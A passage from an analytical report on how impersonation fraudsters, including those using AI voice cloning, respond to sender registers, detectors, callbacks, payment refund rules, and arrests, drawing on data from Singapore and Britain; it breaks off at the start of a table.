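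Fines have added little to those costs. In 2024, the FCC issued one fine under the main robocall law, for $6 million, over calls that used AI to imitate Joe Biden's voice. Neither the FCC nor the Justice Department collected any money that year for violations of that law.

### Singapore's register of text senders

A text message can show a sender's name instead of a number, and many phones group messages that show the same name. A fraudster who sends a text as "DBS" can therefore make it appear directly below real messages from that bank. To prevent this, Singapore created a register of sender names. Organizations could register voluntarily from March 2022, and phone companies blocked texts from anyone else who used a registered name. Registration became compulsory on January 31, 2023, and phones began to show texts from unregistered senders as "Likely-SCAM", according to *Enhanced measures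 against scam SMS* (2023) by IMDA, Singapore's media and telecom regulator.

Scams by text fell 64 percent between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, according to the trade publication Commsrisk. That probably overstates the register's effect, because the comparison may start from a peak. The regulator hurried to set up the register because scam texts had surged (IMDA 2022). The second stage, when registration became compulsory, offers better evidence. Cases fell 70 percent in the three months that followed, according to IMDA.

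The register could not have had a large direct effect on total fraud, because texts accounted for only about 10 percent of scam reports in 2021 and 8 percent in the second quarter of 2022. The register also doesn't cover messaging apps such as WhatsApp, where fraudsters can pick any name and photo.

Singapore's action on calls shows more clearly that fraudsters respond to blocking. In December 2022, phone companies began blocking calls from abroad that falsely displayed Singapore's country code, +65. Attempted calls from abroad with that code fell 97 percent, from about 700 million in the first nine months of 2022 to 18 million in the same months of 2023. The companies judged 12 million of those 18 million to be false and blocked them. Because the totals include blocked calls, the fall means that callers had mostly stopped trying.

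But callers who stopped faking +65 numbers had not necessarily given up fraud. Phone companies blocked over 300 million international calls of all kinds in those nine months of 2023, twice as many as a year earlier. Only 12 million of these were false +65 calls, so the rest must have shown other numbers. Better filters could explain part of the increase. Still, a call from a foreign number is less convincing than one that seems to come from a local bank, so the measure may have lowered the conversion rate even for callers who carried on.

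Total scam cases in Singapore fell for the first time in 2025, from 51,501 to 37,308, according to VietnamPlus' *Singapore records first-ever decline in scam cases* (2026). Police credit their anti-scam strategies and public education. The drop came two years after the register became compulsory, so other measures probably caused much of it. Losses fell less than cases, by 17.9 percent to S$913 million, so the average loss per case rose by about 13 percent. Cases in which fraudsters posed as government officials rose by 123.6 percent, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026), even though Singapore had done more than most countries to stop fraudsters from using official names and numbers.

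Fraudsters in the Philippines may have switched from texts to calls. Altwlkany and colleagues cite a report by the broadcaster ABS-CBN that scam texts there declined in 2025 while scam calls rose 78 percent in the third quarter. These two national totals are not enough to establish that the same people were behind both changes.

### Can software recognize a cloned voice?

If a fraudulent call gets through, software could still analyze the voice and warn the person who answers. Detectors do well on standard test recordings, but their error rates can be up to ten times as high on real-world audio, according to research cited in *SENTRY* (2026). One reason is that detectors often look for traces that voice generators leave at frequencies above 8 kHz, which phone compression discards, as *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) explains. The survey adds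 that most systems learn from English speech, so they may do worse in other languages.

New voice generators can also defeat detectors. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Audio Deepfake Detection with Modular Statistical Transformations* (2026), citing a 2021 benchmark, notes that many detectors fail on kinds of fake missing from their training data. Developers can retrain them on more varied recordings. Lopez, Stemmer and Cordourier Maruri did so in *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) and beat the best single system in a leading detection contest. But privacy rules make real call recordings hard to get, according to *ICLAD* (2026), and a fraudster can test a new clone on commercial detectors before using it. *BreathNet* (2026) reports that a detector trained on the sound of breathing still had trouble telling some real and fake voices apart, and leaves tests on real phone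 calls for later.

Software that looks for faked video probably has the same difficulty with new generators.

Even an accurate detector would flag mostly honest people, because so few calls are fraudulent. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 calls to a bank uses a cloned voice, and that the detector catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest callers. Out of a million calls, 100 are fraudulent and the detector catches 90. It also flags 9,999 honest callers, which is 111 for each fraud it catches. In general,

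honest callers flagged per fraud caught = f × (1 − b) / (h × b)

where b is the share of calls that are fraudulent, h is the share of frauds the detector catches, and f is the share of honest callers it flags. The table keeps h at 90 percent.

| Share of calls that are fraudulent | f = 0.1% | f = 1% | f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 11 | 111 | 1,111 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 | 11 | 111 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |

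If errors become ten times as common outside the laboratory, a detector moves one column to the right. Whether a bank can tolerate that depends on what it does with flagged calls. If an employee who costs $20 an hour spends five minutes on each, catching one fraud costs about $190 with 111 false alarms per fraud caught and about $1,850 with 1,111. If the average fraud takes $2,000, checking the calls is well worth the cost in the first case but barely worth it in the second. If the bank instead hangs up on everyone it flags, it turns away 1 percent of its honest customers in the first case and 10 percent in the second.

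A bank can move down the table by checking only risky calls, such as those asking for a large transfer to a new account. This would also disturb fewer people who have a good reason to use an artificial voice. Some people with disabilities speak through one, and others may have an AI assistant make the call.

Such a detector might not deter fraudsters. The AI caller in the earlier worked example takes in $1.68 per contact. If a detector stopped 90 percent of the frauds, revenue would drop to about 17 cents per contact, still more than the 10 cents each contact costs. A fraudster who found cloned voices unprofitable could also switch to text or hire a person to make the calls.

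### Calling back on a known number

People who call back on a number already on file, rather than one given in the suspicious call or message, don't have to judge whether the voice is real. The new call goes to the real executive, relative or bank, so a false caller ID or a better voice generator doesn't weaken the check.

Calling back to verify a request takes a few minutes of an honest caller's time, but nobody has to accuse the caller of being fake. Suppose a company pays new recipients, or old ones with new account details, 2,000 times a year. If each callback takes ten minutes of an employee's time at $40 an hour, the company spends about $13,000 a year, which is little compared with the cost of a theft like the one from Fideuram.

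The weak point is that people may not make the call. Fraudsters insist on urgency and secrecy to prevent it, and an employee may hesitate to question the chief executive. Requiring the call for every such payment helps, because the employee is then following procedure rather than expressing distrust. The number on file also has to reach the right person. A fraudster might first send a false notice that a supplier's phone number has changed, or persuade a phone company to transfer the real number.

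If potential victims called back 95 percent of the time, the AI caller's takings would fall to about 8 cents per contact, which is less than the cost. So reliable callbacks could make small, high-volume frauds unprofitable. They would do much less to deter a gang like the one that targeted Fideuram, since someone who hopes to steal tens of millions could still profit after failing 19 times out of 20. This argument rests on how callbacks work and on assumed rates. Public figures are hard to find on how often people call back, or on what fraudsters do when a company starts requiring callbacks.

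### What callers do when decoys answer

Decoys that answer calls seem to have changed how some callers behave. Prasad and colleagues compared a passive decoy network, whose only response is "Hello", with one that plays a series of recorded replies. In one campaign, the caller asked for the business owner and hung up on the passive decoy after six seconds of silence. The decoy that played replies kept the caller on the line long enough to record which company the caller claimed to represent. Only 25.5 percent of the recordings from the passive network contained enough speech to analyze, down from 37 percent in a 2020 study.

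The researchers compare this to phishing websites that show a harmless page to security scanners, suggesting that callers hold back their pitch to hide it from decoys. But callers may just want to avoid talking to voicemail, and would then wait for an answer even if decoys didn't exist. The talkative network collected almost ten times as many callback numbers in 2024, but it also received nearly three times as many calls and answered all of them, so the replies account for only part of the difference.

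Callers lose little by waiting a few seconds for an answer, so this suggests adaptation rather than deterrence. The decoy agents at Commonwealth Bank and TPG Telecom are better at holding a conversation, and their operators publish how many calls the bots take or how much of scammers' time they waste. Those figures don't show whether scammers give up. To find out, a phone company could send suspected scam calls to bots for a random half of its customers' numbers and block them for the other half, then count the attempts each half receives over the following months. If attempts fell only for the numbers with bots, the company would still need to check whether the callers had quit or moved on to its competitors' customers.

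## Does slowing or refunding payments change what fraudsters do?

Fraudsters can replace a phone number more easily than a way of getting paid. In 2011 and 2012, a software company's complaints to card networks shut down much of the online trade in counterfeit software. In Britain, an official evaluation found that fraud losses on the main bank transfer system fell by about a fifth after banks became responsible for refunding most victims. But losses rose on payments outside the refund rules, and fraudsters may be making more attempts.

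### Closing the bank accounts behind spam

The Storm botnet's owners made money only if people could pay the pharmacies it advertised. In 2011, several of the researchers who had studied Storm investigated who handled such payments. They visited websites advertised in spam, grouped them by the business behind them, and placed card orders with the larger businesses. Their card issuer could tell them which bank had accepted each payment for the seller. Only 13 banks accepted the payments for the 76 orders that went through. Assuming that each business used the same bank for all its websites, three of these banks handled payments for over 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

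A seller who loses a web address can buy another within minutes for a few dollars, but finding a new bank can take weeks. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) examined what sellers did after losing a bank. Over two years, the researchers attempted 676 orders from 25 pharmacy businesses and 15 sellers of counterfeit software, and 429 went through. Meanwhile, the owners of counterfeited brands made their own test purchases and complained to the card networks, which could fine the sellers' banks. The researchers obtained details of about 170 complaints, so they could compare sellers' accounts that went out of use after a complaint with those that did so without one.

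| | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that went out of use | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |
| Seller used another account at the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Seller moved to a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| Researchers could not buy again | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

After a complaint, sellers were much more likely to change banks. Only the software sellers were also more likely to stop taking the researchers' cards, and that result rests on six of 16 accounts. Those sellers might also have refused the cards because they recognized the researchers as investigators. Other evidence confirms that the software trade was in trouble. One business told its spammers that it was closing because "our bank has stopped working", and a forum member reported that all such businesses had closed.

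One software company had caused most of this. It complained about every seller it could find and then about each new account they opened, so any bank that took on a seller could expect complaints almost immediately. A Latvian bank that served some of the sellers also collapsed at about the same time for unrelated reasons, which may have contributed. Two sellers survived by removing the company's products from their sites, since only a brand's owner could complain about sales of that brand.

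The pharmacies had more money, and the complaints against them were less thorough. Many disguised their sales under the wrong business category, such as groceries or cosmetics. The share of pharmacy payments with the wrong category rose from about 10 percent at the start of the study to close to 70 percent by the end. Some pharmacies demanded identity documents to keep out test buyers, but this put off real customers too. One spammer complained that only about 10 percent of orders now went through.

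Even sellers who found another bank lost money. Banks commonly held back 10 percent of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days, in case customers disputed their payments. A seller who lost an account could therefore forfeit 2.5 to 5 percent of a year's sales, plus any sales missed while looking for a new bank. *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) reached a similar conclusion about services that knock websites offline for a fee. Attacking their payment system limited what they could do and made it riskier for them to accept money.

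### Why mule accounts are easier to replace

Someone who buys fake pills by card can dispute the payment months later. If the seller has vanished, the seller's bank has to cover the refund, so it has reason to vet its customers and hold back some of their money. A victim who pays by bank transfer usually can't dispute the payment this way. The bank holding the mule account that received the money may lose nothing when the fraudster empties it, unless the law makes the bank liable.

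Mule accounts are also harder to find than a pharmacy's bank, which investigators can identify with one purchase for a few tens of dollars. To learn a mule account's number, a decoy may have to keep up a conversation until the fraudster asks for money. By then the fraudster may be using several other accounts, each costing a few hundred dollars. Unlike a pharmacy, which needs an account that lasts for months, a fraudster can profit from an account that receives one large payment.

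The failure of alternative payment methods in *Priceless* is less encouraging for the same reason. Software sellers who switched to PayPal or Bitcoin could not stay in business, probably because most shoppers would rather buy elsewhere than use an unfamiliar way to pay. A fraud victim who believes that a grandchild is in jail is not choosing between sellers, and the fraudster or an AI can spend an hour on the phone explaining how to buy Bitcoin.

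However, bank transfers can offer some advantages of card payments. In October 2024, Britain began requiring the bank that receives a fraudulent transfer to pay half of the victim's refund.

### How the British rules work

Britain had already made it harder to send money to the wrong person. When someone sets up a transfer, their bank checks whether the name they enter matches the name on the receiving account and warns them if it doesn't. The largest banking groups introduced these checks from 2020, covering about 90 percent of transfers, and other firms joined in 2023 and 2024. The checks make it harder to pose as a bank or supplier, because the fraudster has to explain why the account is in another name. They don't help when the victim intends to pay the account's real owner, which can happen when someone buys a car that doesn't exist.

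Refunds were voluntary before October 2024. In 2023, firms that had signed a voluntary code refunded 68 percent of what their customers lost to authorized payment fraud, while most others refunded far less. Since October 2024, rules have required refunds of up to £85,000, normally within five business days, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost. A firm can deduct up to £100 from a refund, and it can refuse to refund a customer who was careless enough, but it can do neither if the customer was vulnerable in a way that affected the fraud. The rules don't cover international payments, transfers to crypto exchanges, or most transfers between a person's own accounts.

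When a bank refunds a victim, the fraudster still keeps the money. Refund rules can therefore deter fraud only indirectly, by giving banks a reason to stop more payments and close more mule accounts.

The main assessment is Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned. It found that payment firms had done both, mostly by improving their monitoring and buying outside tools. Firms that had not signed the voluntary code made the largest changes. The chief executive of one such firm ordered a review of fraud controls after seeing how much refunds might cost. The firm introduced new detection models, held risky payments and monitored incoming money more closely, and its losses were about half what it had forecast.

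### Did fraud fall because of the rules?

Frontier Economics collected data from firms that handle 95 percent of transfers over Faster Payments, Britain's main near-instant payment system. It dated each fraud by the payment rather than the victim's claim, and counted only frauds reported within six months to make recent frauds comparable with older ones. After adjusting for a peak every summer, it found that losses were 21 percent lower in the first year of the rules than in April to December 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. The number of fraudulent payments fell by about 12 percent, from 39,600 to 34,700 a month.

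The rules applied to every firm at once, so the evaluation had no unaffected group for comparison. It looked instead at which firms improved. The five firms that had received the most fraud, relative to their total payments, cut that rate by 52 to 94 percent. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23 percent. We would expect this pattern if the rules worked, because the worst firms faced the largest refund bills. But firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve even without new rules, and many of these firms had weak controls that they might have strengthened anyway. The comparison therefore supports the claim that the rules helped, but it doesn't show how much of the 21 percent they caused.

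By contrast, the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the bank trade association, shows that losses to authorized payment fraud rose 19 percent in 2025, to £576.4 million. But UK Finance counts a fraud when the bank closes the case, and people can take 18 months to report a fake investment, so many of the investment frauds in the 2025 figures must have happened before the rules took effect.

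Late reporting explains only part of the difference. Excluding investment fraud, losses still rose 9 percent in 2025. Losses to purchase fraud, in which people pay for goods that never arrive, rose 20 percent, and buyers usually notice a missing delivery fairly soon. Frontier Economics also found that the number of fraudulent payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, though mostly in low-value frauds, so the first-year fall may not last. But fraud might have grown substantially without the rules, in which case the evaluation understates their effect.

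UK Finance originally reported that fraud cases fell by 20 percent in 2024, according to Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* (2025), but its revised figures show a fall of only 0.4 percent. They also show that losses rose by 5 percent, rather than falling by 2 percent. The earlier figures therefore no longer support the claim that bank controls sharply reduced fraud in 2024.

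None of these figures count failed attempts. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, says in a foreword to UK Finance's report that attempted scams rose 62 percent in 2025 across nine British financial institutions. Better detection can raise such counts. But if attempts really increased while completed payments fell, the rules helped banks block fraud without deterring it.

The worked example of the two callers shows why that is plausible. If each call brings in 21 percent less, the human caller starts losing money. The AI caller's profit falls by only about 22 percent, from $1.58 to $1.23 per contact, and a fraudster can recover the lost profit by making more calls.

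### Impersonation was already falling

UK Finance's figures for losses in each category make it easier to separate the effect of the refund rules from earlier trends. They again count each case when the bank closes it.

| What the fraudster did | Losses 2021 | Losses 2023 | Losses 2025 | Cases 2021 | Cases 2023 | Cases 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posed as the police or a bank | £137.3m | £78.9m | £55.5m | 29,406 | 10,594 | 6,016 |
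| Posed as another organization | £77.5m | £57.3m | £36.9m | 26,227 | 23,562 | 18,435 |
| Posed as a chief executive | £12.7m | £11.6m | £5.6m | 461 | 411 | 197 |
| Redirected an invoice or regular payment | £56.7m | £50.3m | £41.3m | 4,330 | 3,110 | 2,305 |
| Sold goods that never arrived | £64.1m | £85.9m | £118.1m | 99,733 | 156,516 | 175,809 |
| Offered a fake investment | £171.7m | £107.8m | £221.5m | 12,074 | 10,226 | 14,893 |
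| Pretended to be in love | £30.9m | £36.5m | £39.2m | 3,270 | 4,160 | 6,335 |
| Asked for a fee to release a prize, loan or goods | £32.1m | £31.3m | £58.4m | 20,495 | 23,849 | 24,080 |

The first four rows are the closest to impersonation fraud. Their combined losses fell by 30 percent between 2021 and 2023, before the regulator settled the refund rules, and by another 30 percent between 2023 and 2025. Cases in which fraudsters posed as the police or a bank fell by 42 percent in 2022 but by only 23 percent in 2025. The refund rules may have helped sustain the decline, but they did not speed it up.

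Payee checks are one likely cause, since they work against exactly these frauds. UK Finance also credits advertising campaigns and warnings during payment, which tell customers that a real bank will never ask them to move money to a "safe account". Nobody has separated these effects. Total losses to all four kinds of fraud fell while voice cloning was becoming cheap, though the figures don't show whether fraudsters used AI.

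The remaining cases are larger. The average loss to someone posing as the police or a bank nearly doubled, from about £4,700 in 2021 to £9,200 in 2025. Fraudsters may have started targeting richer people, or checks may have stopped mainly the smaller payments. A few very large thefts could also reverse the trend among businesses. British losses to fraudsters posing as chief executives were £5.6 million in 2025, and the transfers from Fideuram were more than ten times that.

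Bank impersonation and investment fraud both fell between 2021 and 2023, which gives little sign that fraudsters switched from one to the other. Investment and purchase fraud also usually start online and suit fraudsters who advertise to strangers rather than phone them, so they may attract different people. But payee checks and warnings do much less against investment and purchase fraud, so someone choosing a fraud today has good reason to prefer them.

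### Did fraud move to payments outside the rules?

| Payment route | Do the refund rules cover it? | Fraudulent payments 2023 | Fraudulent payments 2025 | Losses 2023 | Losses 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster Payments | Mostly | 409,533 | 486,050 | £380.2m | £460.9m |
| CHAPS (large same-day transfers) | Mostly | 449 | 183 | £23.1m | £17.6m |
| BACS (slower transfers) | No | 2,530 | 2,929 | £27.9m | £19.1m |
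| Transfers within one bank | No | 1,646 | 17,959 | £2.6m | £9.2m |
| International transfers | No | 3,302 | 12,312 | £25.9m | £69.6m |

Losses on the three routes outside the rules rose from 12 percent of the total in 2023 to 17 percent in 2025, according to UK Finance. International transfers account for all of the increase. Annual losses on them stayed between £23 million and £28 million from 2020 to 2023, then almost doubled in 2024 and rose another 40 percent in 2025. Which? (2026), a consumer group, sees the growth in international and same-bank fraud as a sign of more sophisticated, AI-driven scams. But AI would presumably help fraudsters on every route, and losses on transfers the rules cover grew much more slowly.

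Fraudsters have no reason to care whether the victim gets a refund. They would move abroad because banks check domestic payments more carefully now that they must cover the losses. Most people Frontier Economics interviewed believed that some fraud had moved in this way. Some firms also said they had taken staff and money away from fighting other kinds of fraud.

Personal customers' losses on international payments rose by an estimated £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If the rules caused all of that rise, fraudsters made up for just over half of the £73 million reduction at home. Payment firms spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year because of the rules, which leaves a basic net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Adding £18 million for frauds that victims had yet to report and subtracting the £39 million changes this to between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million.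 Frontier Economics thinks the true figure is positive, because fraud would probably have grown without the rules and preventing fraud also prevents distress.

Payments to crypto exchanges are the largest route by which fraudsters might be avoiding the rules. Losses on these payments rose from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025, based on a survey of firms that handle 56 percent of Faster Payments. They had been rising steadily since the spring of 2023, well before the rules began, so wider use of crypto probably explains part of the growth. Most of these payments are already in the figures that show a 21 percent fall, even though banks don't have to refund them, so leaving out crypto doesn't explain the fall. If the survey is roughly right, other domestic fraud must have fallen by more than 21 percent.

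Banks can still hold a payment or ask the customer about it before the money becomes crypto, because the victim usually has to send it from a bank account to an exchange first. They have less reason to do so while the rules leave out these transfers. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on the rules for December 2026.

### Chip cards and the move online

Payment cards show what can happen over a longer period. Thieves used to copy a card's magnetic stripe onto a blank card and spend the victim's money in shops. A chip is much harder to copy. Thieves responded partly by using copied British cards in countries where shops still accepted the stripe, so the fraud kept shrinking as more countries adopted chips. They could also use stolen card numbers online, where a chip is no obstacle. UK Finance's figures for the past decade cover both frauds:

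| | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit card losses | £36.9m | £4.7m |
| Counterfeit card cases | 108,597 | 18,477 |
| Online, phone and mail-order losses | £432.3m | £423.5m |
| Online, phone and mail-order cases | 1,437,832 | 3,196,962 |
| All card fraud losses | £618.1m | £594.9m |
| Fraud per £100 spent by card | 8.4p | 5.7p |

Counterfeit losses fell by 87 percent, and online losses did not rise to replace them. Total card fraud fell by 4 percent in cash terms and by about a third relative to spending. This net result is encouraging, but it does not measure the effect of chips. British banks introduced chips about ten years before 2016, so the table misses the years when counterfeiters would have had to choose between going online and giving up. Better fraud screening by banks and shops also affected the totals.

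The number of online cases more than doubled. Counterfeiters moving online cannot explain much of this increase, because it was almost 20 times as large as the drop in counterfeit cases. People now shop online far more, which gives thieves more card numbers to steal and more places to use them.

Online card fraud also shows that friction can cut the gain from each theft without much reducing the total. Banks now often ask online shoppers for a one-time passcode. Thieves get around this by tricking people into revealing the code, but UK Finance reports that the codes have reduced the average loss, which fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025. Over the same period, the number of cases rose so much that total losses barely fell. A thief who uses AI to impersonate banks and ask for codes could likewise make up for smaller takings by stealing from more people.

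### Delays, locks and limits

Delaying a payment helps only if someone discovers the fraud before the money moves. The victim might talk to a relative, their bank might call, or the receiving bank might find that the account belongs to a money mule. Otherwise, the fraudster only has to keep the victim persuaded for longer. That used to take more of a caller's time, but software can now send reassuring messages for a few cents. Longer delays therefore work better against AI-enabled fraud if banks use the time to investigate the receiving account, because AI saves fraudsters less on accounts than on persuading victims.

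Delays also hold up honest customers. During the first year of the British rules, fraud took about £116 of every £1 million sent over Faster Payments. Suppose a bank can identify the riskiest 1 percent of payments by value, and that these contain half of all fraud. For every £1 million sent, the bank would hold £10,000, of which £58 would be fraudulent, so it would delay about £171 of honest payments for each £1 of fraud it caught. At an interest rate of 5 percent, delaying that £171 by one day costs its owners only about 2 pence. The main harm is to the few people whose payments are urgent, such as someone completing a house purchase, so banks need a way to release those payments quickly.

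So far, the British rules don't appear to have caused much harm of this kind. Frontier Economics found more checks and delays, mainly on crypto payments, international payments and payments to suspected mule accounts. Use of Faster Payments kept growing. There is less evidence on transfers that customers start from another company's app. It comes from one provider, whose customers completed roughly the same share of payments as before.

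Singapore has gone further. Since July 2025, its police have been able to order banks to restrict the account of someone who seems about to pay a fraudster and won't listen to warnings. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it. Customers can also lock part of their savings against online transfers. When someone sets up a security token on a new device, banks must wait 12 hours before allowing high-risk actions on the account, which gives the real customer time to notice a takeover.

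These measures address different frauds. A lock works well against a thief who has taken over an account, but a deceived victim can still unlock the money. The police orders are meant to protect that victim. One objection is that the police are stopping adults from spending their own money and will sometimes be wrong. A time limit and access to money for living expenses reduce the harm. The police power began halfway through 2025, so the fall in Singapore's total scam cases that year cannot show its effect.

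Limits on payment size have a different weakness, which is that victims can split a payment across days or operators. Since 2024, California has limited each customer to $1,000 a day at any one operator's crypto kiosks, which are machines that turn cash into cryptocurrency. Suppose a fraudster wants $2,000 and half of the victims realize it is a scam before returning the next day. The average payment falls 25 percent, from $2,000 to $1,500. That would bankrupt the human caller in the worked example but leave the AI caller with most of its profit. A victim could also pay the second $1,000 at another operator's kiosk on the same day.

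British fraudsters already split payments. Victims of romance fraud made an average of 9.7 payments each in 2025, and victims of advance-fee fraud made 3.5, up from 2.3 a year earlier. Frontier Economics also found some evidence that fraudsters encourage victims to make several smaller payments instead of one large one. UK Finance notes that in investment fraud, small early payments may not look unusual to a bank. A limit on a customer's total payments over several weeks would be harder to get around than a limit per payment or per day.

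### Getting the money back

Unlike a refund, a recovered payment reduces what the fraudster earns. In the first year of the British rules, the victims' banks and other payment firms recovered 16 percent of the money in claims that qualified for a refund, according to Frontier Economics. They recovered at least some money in 28 percent of claims. Nobody collected comparable data before the rules, so we can't tell whether recovery has improved.

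The FBI's team got 58 percent of the money frozen in the American incidents it handled in 2025. The FBI chooses cases in which it might still be able to freeze the money, while the British figure covers every qualifying claim, including those from people who took months to realize they had been defrauded. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that the American system is better.

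Speed matters because fraudsters move the money through one mule account after another. Firms told Frontier Economics about many new measures to stop customers from paying fraudsters and to detect incoming fraud, but fewer to stop fraudsters from moving the money on. Plans to make firms share data in real time have stalled. Small firms in particular doubt that sharing would be worth the cost, since it helps little until most others join.

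The AI caller would still profit even if banks were good at recovering payments. If victims' banks recovered 16 percent of the payments that now get through, the caller's revenue would fall from $1.68 to $1.41 per contact, while costs would be 10 cents. Payment tracing is a greater risk to a fraudster who needs each mule account to last, because a bank that traces one payment can close the account before the next arrives.

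### Can a bank persuade a customer who has been coached?

Fraudsters often tell victims what to say if the bank asks questions. They may claim that bank staff are part of an investigation, or that a warning is routine. Someone who thinks an investment is real will probably ignore a general warning about investment fraud, especially if the first few small payments seemed to earn a profit.

In response, some banks have specialists call customers about high-risk payments. Staff describe this as "breaking the spell", according to Frontier Economics. The specialists can ask questions that the fraudster did not prepare the customer to answer.

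Branch staff can also notice signs of fraud that an app can't detect. In April 2025, two customers came into a British branch to withdraw or transfer another £15,000 for a roofing company they had already paid £16,000. The roofers had followed them to the bank and were waiting outside in a van. An employee called the police, who arrested both roofers. According to UK Finance, banks made 12,034 emergency calls in 2025 under the program that trains staff to do this, preventing losses of £58.8 million, or about £4,900 per call. The calls led to 136 arrests.

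But most victims never visit a branch. Losses on payments made in branches fell from £50.0 million in 2023 to £35.8 million in 2025, while losses through mobile banking rose from £165.9 million to £301.8 million. Fraudsters may be steering people away from bank staff, although customers were moving to mobile banking anyway. Banks can try to have the same conversation by phone, but the customer then has to decide which caller is really from the bank. Asking the customer to call back on the number printed on their card avoids that problem.

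### Do refunds make people careless?

People who expect a refund have less reason to check whom they are paying. They might also claim a refund for a fraud that never happened. Either could increase fraud, or at least the number of claims, and so undo part of what banks achieve by stopping payments.

There is little sign in Britain that refunds have made customers more careless or led them to invent claims. In a January 2025 survey, only 24 percent of people knew about the refund rules, so most had no reason to behave differently. Frontier Economics found that firms rejected about 3 percent of claims by value because the customer had been too careless, and 0.5 percent because the customer had made up the fraud. These figures are weak evidence, because firms find carelessness hard to prove and some suspect more false claims than they can show. One firm rejected over a quarter of its claims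 for carelessness, while others rejected none.

Purchase fraud is a better test of whether refunds make people careless, because it is the fraud in which a little more care would help most. Victims got back 78 percent of their losses in 2025, up from 62 percent in 2024. Cases rose by 5 percent, but they had risen by 34 percent in 2023, before refunds became compulsory.

The rules also give customers a reason to be careful with small payments. Firms can deduct up to £100 from a refund, which is about 15 percent of the average purchase-fraud loss of £671, and victims still have to report the fraud and wait for the money. The deduction would matter little to someone about to lose £20,000, but few people would risk that much just because a bank might refund them.

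Awareness of the refund rules could grow as more people receive refunds. In the 18 months to March 2026, firms refunded £316 million, or 88 percent of the losses that qualified, according to the PSR (2026). Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026) reports that refunds reached £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter so far. Researchers could test whether knowing about refunds makes people less careful by repeating the 2025 survey and comparing people who know about the rules with similar people who don't.

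## Do arrests, sanctions and takedowns change what fraudsters do?

Raids and takedowns can cut crime quickly, but the effect often fades within weeks or months because other offenders replace those who were stopped or the same ones start again elsewhere. The most encouraging case for impersonation fraud is a 2016 raid near Mumbai on call centers that posed as the US tax agency. Over the next three years, Americans reported such calls at about 40 percent of the earlier rate. In Southeast Asia, a year and a half of raids, bans and sanctions has scattered the scam industry and closed some of its marketplaces, but there is little sign that its managers are quitting.

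### How likely is a fraudster to be punished?

Two indictments in the tax scam give a rough estimate of one person charged for about every 220 reported victims, and one arrested for about every 560. According to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which investigates people who impersonate the US tax agency, more than 15,800 people had reported paying the callers over $80 million in total by January 2020. An indictment in October 2016 charged 56 people, and agents arrested 21 people in the United States that day. TIGTA reports that another, in September 2018, charged 15 people, of whom agents arrested seven. The estimate leaves out any other prosecutions, which would lower the number of victims per person charged, and any victims who never came forward, who would raise it.

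The average victim paid about $5,060. If every arrest led to a punishment equivalent to a $50,000 loss for the offender, as in the earlier worked example, a 1 in 560 chance of arrest would mean an expected loss of about $89 per victim, or less than 2 percent of the payment. For the expected loss to equal half the payment, the punishment would have to be equivalent to losing about $1.4 million.

The odds of being caught also depend heavily on the offender's role in the scam. In the two weeks ending on August 12, 2026, Singapore's police investigated 270 people over more than 660 scam cases (Chia, 2026, *270 people probed for involvement in scams where victims lost $5.4m*). That is about half as many cases as people in Singapore reported in an average two weeks that year (about 1,300). But the average loss in these cases was about S$8,200, a third of the national average. The suspects were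 between 15 and 80 years old and probably included many owners of mule accounts, whom police can trace through a bank. The person who made the call may be in another country. An investigation also may not lead to a conviction.

Police seldom make an arrest even when they are called promptly. In 2025, emergency calls from British bank staff led to about one arrest per 88 calls.

Foreign offenders can face severe punishment if they are brought to court. *Jail for man fired from Cambodian scam syndicate that targeted S'poreans* (Tan, 2026) reports that a Singapore court jailed a Malaysian for 16 months for joining a Cambodian syndicate that fired him within three days. Police had arrested him in a September 2025 operation against the syndicate. In March 2026, Cambodia adopted a law that allows life sentences for online scam operations.

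Most people whom Cambodian police find at scam sites do not appear to go on trial. The government says it detained nearly 30,000 suspects between July 2025 and August 20, 2026, and placed 3,477 (about 12 percent) in pretrial detention, according to ABC News' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026). It also says it rescued and deported 58,266 foreigners. Many people in the compounds were trafficking victims, and a low prosecution rate among them is not a failure. But Mark Taylor, a consultant who used to work on trafficking in Cambodia, says the authorities arrested forced workers and avoided the vast majority of bosses. If he is right, the arrests fell mainly on the people whom punishment was least able to deter.

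### The Mumbai call-center raid

On October 4, 2016, Indian police raided call centers outside Mumbai whose workers phoned Americans, claimed to be from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and demanded payment of fake tax debts. *Dozens Arrested In IRS Phone Scam Call Center Raids* (Erb, 2016) reports that police, acting on a tip, detained more than 750 workers and arrested 70. The raids are the closest available test of what happens when police suddenly remove a large group of impersonators.

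Reports of the tax scam to an American consumer group's scam tracker dropped sharply within three weeks of the raid, according to Don't Mess With Taxes' *Fewer fake IRS agent scam calls following India's raids* (2016). The scam had previously made up around a quarter of the tracker's reports. Three weeks is too short a period to show a lasting effect.

In a notice issued soon after the October 2016 indictment, TIGTA said more than 1.8 million people had reported a call since the fall of 2013. By January 2020, its total was more than 2.5 million.

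| | Reports added | Approximate months | Reports per month |
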